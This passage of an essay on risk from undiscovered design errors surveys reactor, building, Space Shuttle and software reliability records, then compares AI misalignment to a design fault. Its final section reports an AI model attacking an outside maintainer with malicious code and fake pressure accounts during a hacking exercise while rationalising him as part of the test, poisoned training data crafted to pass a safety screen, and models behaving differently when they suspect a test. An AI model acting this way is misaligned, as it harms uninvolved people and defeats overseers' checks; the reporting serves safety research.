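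Siu and colleagues reject the worldwide count of accidents as a basis for regulating plants, but they say a large gap between the count and the assessments should prompt analysts to examine their usual modeling practices. That seems right, though the gap cannot show how much risk comes from design errors, because the count includes accidents from every cause and the assessments may have underestimated any of them.

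### Why buildings fail

Structural failures are far more numerous than reactor accidents, and engineers have surveyed them since the 1970s. *Human and organizational factors influencing structural safety* (Ren, Terwel and van Gelder, 2023), a review of 216 publications, reports that many studies attribute 60 to 90 percent of structural failures to human error. An early survey by Hauser of 800 failures in Europe concluded that most began with avoidable mistakes in design or construction, such as insufficient knowledge or underestimating some influence on the structure. Miroslav Matousek and Jörg Schneider's 1976 survey, published in Zurich, also covered 800 cases, so the two probably draw on the same collection. *Comparison of tunnel failure frequencies and failure probabilities* (Proske, Spyridis and Heinzelmann, 2019) similarly reports that design and construction errors are the main causes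 of tunnel collapses, while accidental effects cause only about 20 percent of failures.

These percentages depend on how investigators assign causes. A roof's collapse under heavy snow could be attributed to the snow, to the designer leaving out a brace, or to the firm lacking money for a second check. Hadipriono and Wang distinguished triggering causes such as a storm, enabling causes such as a weakness already in the structure, and procedural causes such as poor inspection. Survey compilers who record only one cause per failure have to choose among them. Ren and colleagues complain that most investigators stop as soon as they find a mistake and never ask what led a competent person to make it.

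The label can also cover almost anything. A British inquiry in the 1970s, cited by Ren and colleagues, found that hardly any failures lay beyond the technology of their time. By that standard nearly every failure is an error, and Taylor met the same difficulty with reactor incidents. Some of the four failed metal bridges that Sibly and Walker studied are hard to classify. Their designers had relied on practices that had worked before and introduced a new kind of structural behavior without realizing it, which could be called a mistake or the limit of what the profession then knew.

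Structures seem to fail less often than calculated, although they should fail more often if errors cause most failures and the calculation leaves them out. *Comparison of the collapse frequency and failure probability of buildings* reports that calculated failure probabilities are on average higher than observed collapse frequencies. Proske, a civil engineer, has compared the two for bridges, dams, tunnels, retaining walls and buildings, and has usually found the same.

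If buildings collapsed exactly as often as calculated and gross errors caused 80 percent of the collapses, the other 20 percent would happen at a fifth of the calculated rate. Those are the only collapses the calculation covers. Observed collapses are rarer than calculated, so the calculation probably overestimates collapses without a gross error by more than a factor of five.

There are several likely reasons. The calculated probabilities are notional, and their inputs follow cautious conventions. They usually describe one beam or column reaching its limit, and a building often survives that because neighboring beams and columns take up the load. Occupants may also notice cracks and leave, or owners may repair the structure before anything falls. Recorded collapse frequencies also differ widely between countries, and the surveys often cover more than collapses. For example, Ren (2024), in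 *Human and Organizational Factors Influencing Structural Safety*, also counts serious damage, deterioration and loss of function as failures.

So leaving out human error has not made the published probabilities for buildings too low overall, because cautious conventions elsewhere in the calculation more than offset it. The omission can still mislead engineers, as in the earlier choice between a stronger structure and an extra check. The code writers did not design the conventions to offset human error, and the conventions might not do so for a new type of structure.

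### The Space Shuttle in hindsight

NASA flew its Space Shuttles 135 times and lost two with their crews, about one flight in 68. Challenger broke up in 1986 on the 25th flight, after hot gas leaked past a rubber O-ring seal in a booster rocket and reached the external fuel tank. Columbia broke up in 2003 on the 113th flight. Insulating foam from the tank had punctured the edge of its wing during launch, and hot gas entered through the hole during reentry. *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Everett and Dezfuli, 2018) gives both accidents as examples of underappreciated interactions between parts of a system.

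In the early years NASA relied mostly on lists of possible failures and hazards, and did not calculate a reliable figure for the overall risk. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated Challenger, found that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100.

*Shuttle Risk Progression*, by Hamlin and colleagues, estimated in hindsight the risk of losing the vehicle and crew at successive points in the Shuttle program, starting with the first flight. It used NASA's final risk assessment, which included what engineers had learned from both accidents and 30 years of flights. For flights before engineers corrected a condition, the model included that condition. Others could then compare these estimates with the risk an assessment would have shown using only the causes known at the time.

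Everett and Dezfuli plot the two curves and conclude that early in the program, an assessment of the known causes would have captured only a small fraction of the total risk. In an invented example, the known causes have a 1 in 200 chance of destroying a vehicle on each flight, and two unrecognized causes have a 1 in 50 chance each. The total risk is then about 4.5 percent per flight, and the known causes make up a ninth of it. More data about the known causes would improve the estimate of that ninth but still leave out the rest.

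A follow-up, *Shuttle Risk Progression* (2013), found that the risk changed in steps rather than falling smoothly with more flights, as one would expect if most of it came from particular faults that engineers found and removed. The risk could also go up, for example when NASA gave up some safety margin to gain performance.

This is the clearest evidence in any of the three fields that a calculation limited to known causes can greatly underestimate risk. But the early figure is a reconstruction, because NASA had no such assessment when the Shuttle first flew. The estimate of the total also depends partly on hindsight. Hamlin and colleagues could add back only the faults that someone had eventually found, so their total is too low if others stayed hidden. However, knowing that a fault destroyed a vehicle may lead an analyst to rate it as more dangerous than it was. Foam had struck Shuttles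 on many flights without causing a loss, and engineers had seen damaged O-rings before Challenger, so part of the gap consists of dangers that people had noticed but misjudged.

### What the three records support

In all three fields, a substantial share of the serious events involved faults that had been present from the start and that engineers had missed or underrated. Such faults appear in three of the five reactor precursors of 1997, in most failures in the structural surveys and in both Shuttle losses. The shares aren't comparable, because each field defines these faults differently, but together they show that design errors are common enough to matter.

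The records do not agree on how far the calculated figures are wrong, or even in which direction.

| | Calculated figure compared with the record | Main doubt about the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Reactors | Lower than the world's accident count, but compatible with the American one | Plants differ, and there have been few accidents |
| Buildings | Higher on average than observed collapse frequencies | A calculated failure is often not a collapse |
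| Space Shuttle, early flights | Far lower than the risk that later came to light | Analysts reconstructed both figures afterward |

An analyst therefore can't correct for the omission by multiplying every calculated probability by the same factor. The most likely explanation for the differences is that the Shuttle was the first vehicle of its kind and flew with thin margins, while building codes rest on long experience and cautious conventions. American reactors are probably somewhere in between. If so, leaving out design errors is most dangerous for new designs, for which there is also the least evidence. This is only a hypothesis, because the three fields differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't test it.

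None of the three records compares systems whose analysts counted design errors with similar systems whose analysts did not, so there is no direct evidence on whether including the errors would have prevented any of these accidents. It is unclear whether estimating the chance of a weak seal or a low sea wall would have changed what engineers did. An estimate might have made a difference at Haddam Neck, if it had been high enough that someone checked the pipe. NASA had years of harmless foam strikes to reassure it, so an honest estimate made before Columbia might still have been too low.

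## Methods for putting a number on faults nobody has found

Engineers have dealt with the risk from undiscovered design errors in three ways. Some add an event for unknown causes to the fault tree. Others estimate the probability that a system contains no faults. The committees behind several major standards decline to give a number and require careful development instead.

### An event for unknown causes

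Everett and Dezfuli add an event called "unknown failure causes" to the fault tree to cover the causes that an ordinary PRA leaves out. The event sits under an "or" gate beside the known causes. Analysts can add it for the whole system or for any subsystem.

No failure data exist for such an event, so its size has to come from a belief about the total. If PT is the probability of failure from any cause and PK the probability from known causes, and the two kinds of cause are independent, the probability of failure from unknown causes is

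PU = (PT − PK) / (1 − PK).

If the probability is 10 percent from known causes and 30 percent in total, PU is 0.20 / 0.90, or about 22 percent. This is slightly more than the 20-point difference because both kinds of cause would occur together in about 2 percent of cases.

The estimate of total risk comes from experience with similar systems. Everett and Dezfuli point out that the failure probability of launch vehicles has historically not fallen below around 1 in 200 per launch, so a new design is unlikely to do better than about 1 in 500. Suppose a PRA of a new rocket gives 1 in 2,000. Even if the total is as low as 1 in 500, unknown causes contribute about 1 in 670, or three-quarters of the risk.

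A PRA result is also evidence about the total risk. To use it this way, Everett and Dezfuli define a completeness factor, PK/PT, as the fraction of the total risk that the analysis has captured. In their example the factor averages 0.3, which they describe as roughly consistent with NASA's guidelines for new systems built under time pressure, such as the Shuttle. A PRA result of 10 percent then suggests a total of about 33 percent. Everett and Dezfuli combine this with a prior belief of 30 percent to get a revised total of 32 percent. A manager who saw only the PRA result might accept a system that they would reject if they saw the revised total.

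Successful flights also tell analysts more under this method. Ten successful launches hardly change the estimated failure rate of a valve with thousands of records. But if an unknown cause would destroy one rocket in five, ten successes in a row would happen only about 11 percent of the time, so they are good evidence against a cause that large.

The main objection is that the estimate depends on a prior belief about the total risk, and a new kind of system has no record to base that belief on. Everett and Dezfuli reply that most engineered systems evolve from earlier ones, and that someone with no belief about the total has no grounds even to suspect unknown causes. The second reply is weak, because an engineer can have good reason to expect surprises from an unfamiliar machine without knowing whether it will be lost once in 10 uses or once in 1,000. If the PRA gives 1 in 2,000, the risk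 from unknown causes is about 1 in 10 under the first belief and 1 in 2,000 under the second. Nearly all of that difference comes from the prior, and the PRA does little to show which estimate is right.

An analyst can also get a wrong answer by applying the formula again after a repair without lowering the total. Suppose engineers halve the known risk in the first example, from 10 to 5 percent. If the analyst still assumes a total of 30 percent, the formula's figure for unknown causes rises from 22 to 26 percent, as if the repair had created new ones. The figure for unknown causes should stay at 22 percent, and the total should fall to about 26 percent.

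Another objection is that analysts must make too many judgments, since every event in the tree needs a prior and a completeness factor. Everett and Dezfuli answer that analysts doing an ordinary PRA make the same judgments by default, and as optimistically as possible, because they treat the list of causes as complete.

### How far testing can go

Engineers who have no record of similar systems can test the new system to build a record. Testing can support modest claims about reliability, but two papers from 1993 showed that it takes far too long to support the most demanding ones.

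Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system allowed at most a 1 in a billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. At that limit, its mean time to failure is 10 billion hours, so testers running one copy would wait about 1.1 million years on average to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait an average of 114 years.

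Some engineers hoped to shorten testing with reliability growth models. Testers fix each bug as it appears, record how the failure rate falls and extrapolate the trend. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which fixing bugs had cut one program's failure probability from 98 percent per input to less than 0.1 percent. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target failure rate after 23 bugs were fixed, but finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

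Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why debugging improves reliability more slowly over time. Bugs that cause frequent failures show up early, so the remaining bugs rarely cause failures and removing each one helps less. In one set of large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Fixing a bug can also introduce a new one, and testers can rule that out only by running the software for a long time again.

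Littlewood and Strigini also say that an assessor who starts with no other information and sees a program run for some time without failure should give it an even chance of running that long again. To expect another billion hours without failure, the assessor would need to have seen a billion already. Any stronger claim has to rest on what the assessor believed before the test.

These limits apply less to a protection system that acts only in emergencies, because testers can simulate years of emergencies in a short time. Littlewood and Rushby think realistic random testing can support claims of failure probabilities as low as about 1 in 10,000 per demand. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) add in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, which looks back at their earlier paper, that faster computers have made much longer simulated tests possible. Doubts about the test itself then matter more,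 such as whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that marks answers right or wrong can be trusted.

### The probability that there is no fault

Before testing, an assessor could hold a belief about a program's failure rate or a belief that it contains no dangerous fault. The second kind has an advantage for long-lived systems. *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) gives the example of a system that will face 10,000 demands in its lifetime. To be 90 percent sure that it never fails, an assessor could try to show that it fails on at most 1 demand in 100,000. Being 90 percent confident that it has no fault would also be enough, and would still be enough if the lifetime were a million demands, because a program without faults never fails.

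*Assessing the risk due to software faults* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1998) describes an old argument between a "statistical" camp, which wanted claims to rest on realistic testing or operation, and a "perfectionist" camp. Estimating the probability that software has no faults offers a way to resolve the argument, because evidence of careful design and proof can then count in the same calculation as test results.

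Strigini and Povyakalo count a program as fault-free if it has no faults that would cause a dangerous failure in its intended use, so a misspelled label on a screen doesn't matter.

### What a clean test record shows

Suppose an assessor has a credence of 10 percent that a program contains a fault, and knows that such a fault would be triggered on 1 demand in 1,000. The program then passes 1,000 tests drawn at random from realistic demands. If the fault exists, the chance of a clean record is 0.999^1000, or about 37 percent. If it doesn't, a clean record is certain. By Bayes' theorem the credence becomes

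(0.1 × 0.37) / (0.1 × 0.37 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.04.

The probability of failure on the next demand falls from 10 in 100,000 to about 3.9 in 100,000. After 5,000 tests without a failure, the probability that the fault exists would be below 0.1 percent.

If the tests never include the condition that triggers a fault, the record will be clean whether or not the fault exists, so a 10 percent credence that it exists stays at 10 percent after any number of tests. The routine pump tests at Haddam Neck left out the triggering condition. If the trigger occurs in testing, but ten times less often than in real use, the credence falls only to 9.1 percent.

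In practice, assessors don't know the trigger chance either. The table shows the credence in the fault after 1,000 clean tests for several trigger chances, starting from 10 percent each time.

| Chance that a demand triggers the fault | Credence in the fault after the tests | Probability that the next demand fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5 in a million | 0.005 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.9% | 3.9 in 100,000 |
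| 1 in 10,000 | 9.1% | 0.9 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.9% | 0.1 in 100,000 |

Tests would almost certainly have exposed a fault that is triggered often, and a fault that is triggered very rarely is unlikely to cause a failure on the next demand. The most dangerous possibility is in between. Strigini and Povyakalo prove that this worst case always exists, and that an assessor can find it without knowing anything about the trigger chance. In this approach, called conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, here a 90 percent credence that there is no fault, and then calculates with whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the worst answer. After 1,000 clean tests, the worst trigger chance is very close to 1 in 1,000, so the highest failure probability the assessor has to accept for the next demand is about 3.9 in 100,000.

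The worst case depends on how many future demands the question covers. Over a million demands, a fault triggered once in 100,000 would almost certainly cause a failure, and passing 1,000 tests would barely reduce the probability that such a fault exists. In the worst case, the chance of at least one failure over those million demands therefore stays near 10 percent.

Assuming the worst can require a lot of testing. A more common way to represent ignorance is a uniform prior, which treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. This prior implies that the program will fail half the time, but Strigini and Povyakalo call its caution deceptive, because a few clean tests eliminate the high failure probabilities and confidence then grows too quickly. With the uniform prior, an assessor needs 4,602 clean tests to be 99 percent sure that the next 46 demands will succeed. *Conservative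 Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) keeps only the credence that this prior gives to each of three ranges of failure probability and assumes the worst within each range. The assessor then needs about 39,000 to 47,000 clean tests, depending on where the ranges begin and end.

These calculations assume that the tests are independent. If every test exercises the program in much the same way, a thousand successes may be little better evidence than one. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) allows for correlation between tests. A long record without failures could then mean either that the program has no faults or that the tests all had to give the same result, and more tests of the same kind can't distinguish between the two.

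### Certifying an aircraft in stages

A strong prior belief combined with testing can support claims that testing alone cannot. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, consider an assessor who is 95 percent confident that a system has no faults. After a test of any length without failures, the worst-case probability that the system will run without failure for another ten or so times the length of the test is about 96 percent. An assessor with no prior information would give only an even chance of it running without failure for another period as long as the test.

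Bloomfield and Rushby use this to explain how regulators can reasonably approve an aircraft that may fly for a billion hours. In its first year the fleet might fly 100,000 hours, for which 10,000 hours of failure-free testing would be enough. Each year of failure-free operation then supports the forecast for a larger fleet the next year. The earliest passengers face the greatest estimated risk, though Bloomfield and Rushby argue that it is tolerable throughout. The reasoning also assumes that future operation will resemble past operation, so a software update could make some of the evidence less relevant.

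### A second channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby apply the probability of having no faults to systems with a backup. Their example is the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The main system runs about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody thought it plausible to claim that such a complex program had no faults. It was required to have a failure probability of at most 1 in 1,000 per demand. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler, so engineers might have argued that its design has no faults.

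An analyst can't simply multiply the failure probabilities of two complex channels, because some demands are harder to handle than others, and a demand that defeats one channel is more likely to defeat the other. Littlewood and Rushby instead multiply the probability that the main channel fails, pA, by the probability that the backup contains any fault, pB. Whether the backup contains a fault doesn't vary from one demand to the next, so a difficult demand doesn't change pB. They conservatively assume that a backup with a fault always fails when the main channel does, so the system's failure probability is at most pA × pB.

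This covers the two channels but not mistakes that affect both, such as a wrong idea of when the reactor should shut down. Littlewood and Rushby add a separate probability, C, for those. With C at 1 in 100,000, pA at 1 in 1,000 and pB at 1 in 100, the total is

0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00002,

or 2 in 100,000. If engineers improved both channels until pA and pB were 1 in 10,000, the product would fall a thousandfold, but the total would only halve, because C would remain.

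An Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in 2005 shows the kind of shared mistake that C has to cover. Two engines stopped because their tanks had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers managed the fuel, and the aircraft used whichever one it rated healthier. The one in use had a fault that kept its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning system ignored it unless both computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby trace both the choice of computer and the ignored monitor to the same mistaken idea of how to judge a computer's health.

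The values of pA and pB are uncertain. Littlewood and Rushby report a result from Littlewood and Povyakalo's *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, which is that an assessor can multiply the claims and add the doubts. For example, someone who is 95 percent confident that pA is below 1 in 10,000, and 90 percent confident of the same for pB, can be at least 85 percent confident that the product is below 1 in 100 million.

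The main objection to this approach is that hardly anyone has practice judging how likely a program is to be free of faults. Littlewood and Rushby wrote in 2012 that they had little idea what values assessors would give. Past products aren't much help, since a program that has run for years without failure may still contain a fault. A method's track record is also usually short. By a rule that Littlewood and Strigini use, an assessor who knows only that a method succeeded in all ten of its projects should give the next project an 11/12 chance of success, or about 92 percent. A method that leaves a dangerous fault in one program in ten would still produce ten programs in a row without one about 35 percent of the time.

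A single failure caused by a design fault also rules out the claim that a program is free of such faults. Strigini and Povyakalo see this as an advantage, because engineers who believed a product was practically immune to design faults would normally withdraw it after such a failure and start the argument again.

### Careful development instead of a number

IEC 61508, a safety standard for electronic systems, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels. At the highest, a protection system should fail on fewer than 1 demand in 10,000. Engineers calculate whether random hardware failures stay within the target. For systematic failures, the standard instead calls for specified development and checking methods, which are stricter at higher levels. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, it also highly recommends probabilistic testing when engineers validate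 software at the top level, while recognizing that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

In aviation, failures that would prevent a safe landing must be rarer than about 1 in a billion flight hours, but the software standard, DO-178C, doesn't require developers to calculate how often their software will fail. It gives them a list of objectives, such as checking the code against its requirements, and the list is longer for software whose failure would be more serious. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) gives 71 objectives for the most critical software (Level A), 69 for Level B, 62 for Level C and 26 for Level D. The standard offers no guidance on predicting reliability from features of the development process, because available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

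Prescribing a level of rigor avoids false precision, and developers know what they have to do. The main objection is that nobody has shown how well a given level of rigor predicts the rate of faults. Strigini and Povyakalo say there is no scientific basis for claiming that a particular set of precautions will bring the failure rate below a given threshold. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini were astonished that users of IEC 61508 still didn't agree on what a system's integrity level shows about its reliability. They also complained that nobody was collecting simple evidence, such as how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false.

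Evidence that a software standard works is difficult to collect. Rushby and colleagues point out that safety-critical software should be good enough for final checks to find no faults and for users to see no failures, so counting faults can't show whether the standard works. They propose two rough tests. Researchers could ask certifiers how many of 100 programs that met a group of objectives would ever fail because of a particular kind of mistake, or count how many such programs have never failed in service. The first test measures opinion, and the second misses faults that haven't yet been triggered.

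The good safety record of commercial aircraft is evidence that the aviation system works as a whole. It doesn't show which certification objectives matter, because airlines and manufacturers also investigate incidents, correct known faults and use backups. Certified software can also have a faulty design. In 2008 an Airbus A330 had an accident near Learmonth, Australia, because its software used a poor method for filtering out false readings of the aircraft's angle to the airflow.

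Declining to give a number may also reduce safety. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Standards are therefore unlikely to require it, and a developer who only follows the standard may miss a chance to reduce risk.

Some engineers argue that assigning a probability to design faults wastes effort and tempts people to deceive themselves. Defenders of the aviation approach also cite the 1993 results on testing, since a regulator can't reasonably demand a demonstration that would take a million years. Littlewood and Strigini accept that the demonstration is infeasible, but they don't think this justifies leaving probabilities out, because engineers who disagree about which development practices are better are disagreeing about which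 ones lead to fewer accidents, and that is a question about probabilities.

### What each approach needs, and who can check it

| | What assessors need | What they get | What others can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event for unknown causes | A belief about the total risk, or about how complete the PRA is | A probability that fits into the fault tree | The arithmetic, and the belief if there is a record of similar systems |
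| A probability of no fault | A starting credence, and clean tests that resemble real use | An upper limit on the failure probability | The mathematics and the tests, but hardly the starting credence |
| Graded rigor | Records of how the developers worked | A certified level, without a failure probability for design faults | Whether the developers did the work, but not how much risk it removed |

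Regulators prefer standards partly because an auditor can check compliance more easily than anyone can check a prior. But a plant owner can't determine from compliance alone whether a backup is worth its cost. The NRC's bounding probability for digital control software is a compromise between giving no number and trusting an assessor's estimate.

Assessors can also combine the approaches. Rushby and colleagues interpret certification as a way to gain confidence that software has no faults. On that interpretation, assessors could convert a level of rigor into an initial probability that the software is fault-free, revise it using test results, and enter the result in a fault tree as an ordinary event.

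The weak point is converting a level of rigor into a credence that the program has a fault. Suppose a program passes 1,000 realistic tests. If the assessor's credence in a fault was 1 percent before testing, conservative inference limits the probability of failure on the next demand to about 0.4 in 100,000. If it was 10 percent, the limit is 3.9 in 100,000, and if it was 50 percent, the limit is 28 in 100,000. The same test record supports claims that differ by a factor of 75, and little published evidence shows which starting credence a given level of rigor justifies. Strigini and Povyakalo therefore expect the method to be useful first to companies that keep good records of their own past products.

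## Whether misalignment from training is like a design error

An assessor who gives a program a 10 percent chance of containing a dangerous fault is estimating something definite, since the code either contains such a fault or doesn't. It is less clear that misalignment is a definite fact about an AI model. Developers adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its responses, until it does well on training tasks, rather than writing its behavior line by line. This process can leave it with goals or habits that nobody intended.

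### What a model shares with a narrow pipe

Misalignment at first looks like a design error on all four points that earlier separated design errors from random failures. Developers finalize the weights before release, and weights don't wear out. Every copy has the same weights, so if a company runs 10,000 copies of a misaligned model, they all share the same flaw, like the 100 plants that shared one faulty design.

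Extra copies also give little protection against a fault they share. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran a hacking exercise with live internet access. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 was supposed to retrieve data from a simulated network. In one run it submitted malicious code to an uninvolved person's software project and created fake accounts to press that person to accept it. In its reasoning, the model described the person as part of the exercise.

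Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, later asked several models whether this maintainer was real, and compiled 15 invalid arguments the models gave that the maintainer was not. One was that the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human developers also use. Mythos 5 gave such arguments most often, but two other Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, favored much the same ones. If either had reviewed the attack, it might have accepted the same excuse.

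Misalignment from training also has the same remedy as a design error, which is to change the design. Restarting a misaligned copy restores the same weights, so developers have to change the model by further training. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise such training for ten failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods reduced the failures, even on a test that the agents had not optimized for. Anthropic cautions in its summary of the study that such tests are only proxies for real misbehavior, and that nobody checked whether the gains survive extensive training on other tasks. Later training adjusts the same weights that hold the correction, whereas replacing a plant's pumps leaves a widened pipe unchanged.

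### No drawing to check against

An inspector can measure a pipe and check whether it can carry the flow the plant needs. Developers can write down how a model should behave, but nobody can work out from that what the weights should be, so nobody can pick out the wrong ones. In *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a former ExxonMobil engineer makes the related complaint that safety engineers usually have years of failure records and detailed causal models of their plant, whereas AI companies have benchmarks.

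Developers could check the training data instead, much as a builder checks the steel before using it. Recent experiments suggest this check can miss harmful data. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) told a Claude model to write training data that would misalign a small research model and still pass a safety screen. Given enough attempts, it succeeded. The researchers let Claude practice against the screen, which is only one of Anthropic's defenses, so the result doesn't show how often harmful data gets through by accident.

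The same examples can do little in one training set and misalign a small model in another, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*. A developer who checks each batch separately could pass them all and still miss a fault that comes from combining them. Engels and Nanda (2026) of Google DeepMind report in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* that removing examples of an unwanted behavior from the training data often fails to remove the behavior from the model. They still don't know exactly which examples cause it.

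Measurements inside a model can partly substitute for a design drawing. Wang et al. (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, studied models that became broadly misaligned after training on a narrow task. By comparing a model's internal activity before and after this training, they found a feature that can predict whether a model will misbehave in this way. The substitute is only partial because the method detects a kind of misalignment that researchers have already produced and studied.

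Taylor's definition counts something as a design error if, in hindsight, another design would have been preferable, so it can apply to a trained model, which has no design drawing. A model's habit would meet the definition if it led developers to retrain the model. But without a drawing, developers have to find such habits mostly by watching what the model does.

### Present, absent or somewhere in between

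Thadani told the commissioners that a plant either has a design problem or doesn't. It is hard to say the same of Mythos 5, because the same weights misbehaved in only some runs of the exercise. UK AISI's *Incident Report* lists unsanctioned actions against real people or organizations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of those ten were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, a rate of about one in five.

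Järviniemi and colleagues then replayed the attack with simulated tools. They started from Mythos 5's own summary of its progress just before it submitted the malicious code, added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise, and let the model continue. They also wrote 100 new hacking scenarios that tempt a model to attack an outsider.

| Situation | What Mythos 5 did |
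|---|---|
| Original exercise, on the live internet | Took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs |
| 100 new simulated scenarios | Tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs |
| Replay with all 16 statements added | Continued the attack in all 25 runs |
| Same replay, plus an instruction not to attack | Continued the attack in 3 of 25 runs |

The rows count somewhat different things, and the replays start after the attack has begun. Even so, the rows show that no single failure rate describes Mythos 5. As with a software bug, the rate depends on which inputs arrive. An AI model adds a second source of chance, because it usually picks its words partly at random and so can respond differently to the same input.

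The choice of denominator matters just as much in real use. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts that found four cases of Claude models breaking into outside systems, or 1 in 120 million. An earlier search covered only hacking tests in which Claude might have had internet access, and it found three of the four cases in about 141,000 transcripts, or 1 in 47,000. The second rate is about 2,500 times higher because it leaves out transcripts in which such a break-in could hardly have happened.

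It is also unclear what a model without the fault would look like. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) defines alignment as whether a model "reliably acts as intended", and reliability comes in degrees. Anthropic's later model Opus 5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code in 300 runs across the 100 scenarios. Even if the runs were independent, that result would be compatible with a rate of up to 1 percent, and the evidence is weaker than that because each scenario appears three times. Strigini and Povyakalo could ask how likely a program is to have no dangerous fault, but for an AI model an assessor probably has to choose a tolerable rate of failure first and then ask how likely the model is to stay below it.

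### Consistent and inconsistent errors

If a model misbehaves in only some runs, part of its error may be closer to random failure than to design error. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this with a standard statistical identity:

error = bias² + variance.

When a model tries the same task many times, bias is the part of its error that stays the same and variance is the part that changes. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence". They usually took at least 30 samples per question from 2025 models, including Anthropic's Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety.

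Variance accounted for a larger share of the error when models reasoned longer or took more actions. In one family of open models, larger versions made more consistent errors on easy questions but tended to make less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

These results qualify the claim that extra copies don't help. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from o4-mini, variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers, but bias didn't change. If a model gets every question wrong 20 percent of the time, at random, a majority vote of five runs is wrong only about 6 percent of the time. If the model instead always fails the same 20 percent of questions, the vote is still wrong on 20 percent of them. Voting can also do harm, because if a model attacks in 60 percent of runs, a majority of five will favor the attack 68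 percent of the time. Hägele and colleagues add that averaging is often impractical for agents, since they can't undo actions they have already taken.

They conclude that advanced AI will sometimes cause "industrial accidents" through unpredictable misbehavior, but is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. In *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, Kinne (2026) accepts the measurements but not this conclusion, arguing that the method needs tasks with known right answers and so can't detect a model whose outputs stay consistent while drifting away from reality in open-ended work. (Kinne founded a company with a method for detecting such drift.) The objection is fair for open-ended work, but where the right answer is known, consistent drift would show up as bias.

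Kinne also takes the paper to mean that organizations should prevent accidents rather than constrain misaligned goals, which overstates its conclusion. Hägele and colleagues say their results make research on badly specified goals relatively more important. They believe their tasks had no serious mismatch between what training rewarded and what developers wanted, and they expect bias to dominate where such a mismatch exists.

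A model can also misbehave inconsistently across runs and still act purposefully within a run. If each run is scored 1 when the model misbehaves and 0 when it doesn't, and it misbehaves in a fraction e of runs, the squared bias is e² and the variance is e(1 − e). Variance is then a fraction 1 − e of the total error, so misbehavior in a small minority of runs counts as mostly variance, however purposeful it is. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 21 percent of its runs, so by this measure 79 percent of its error is variance. But in the worst run it used malicious code and fake accounts and tried to trick other AI assistants, all toward a single end.

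### Behavior under inspection

A model may behave better when its input looks like a test, whereas measuring a pipe doesn't make it wider. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through their 100 scenarios. They read the models' written reasoning to see why runs stopped short of an attack and whether the models suspected their alignment was being tested.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given in other runs |
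|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

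The newer Claude models attacked far less often than Mythos 5, but this may not mean that Anthropic had largely fixed the fault. Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned a possible alignment test in only 2 percent of runs, and the newer models' reasoning did so much more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues don't credit the improvement to better alignment. GPT-5.5 made no attacks, but its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might have attacked if attacking had been easier.

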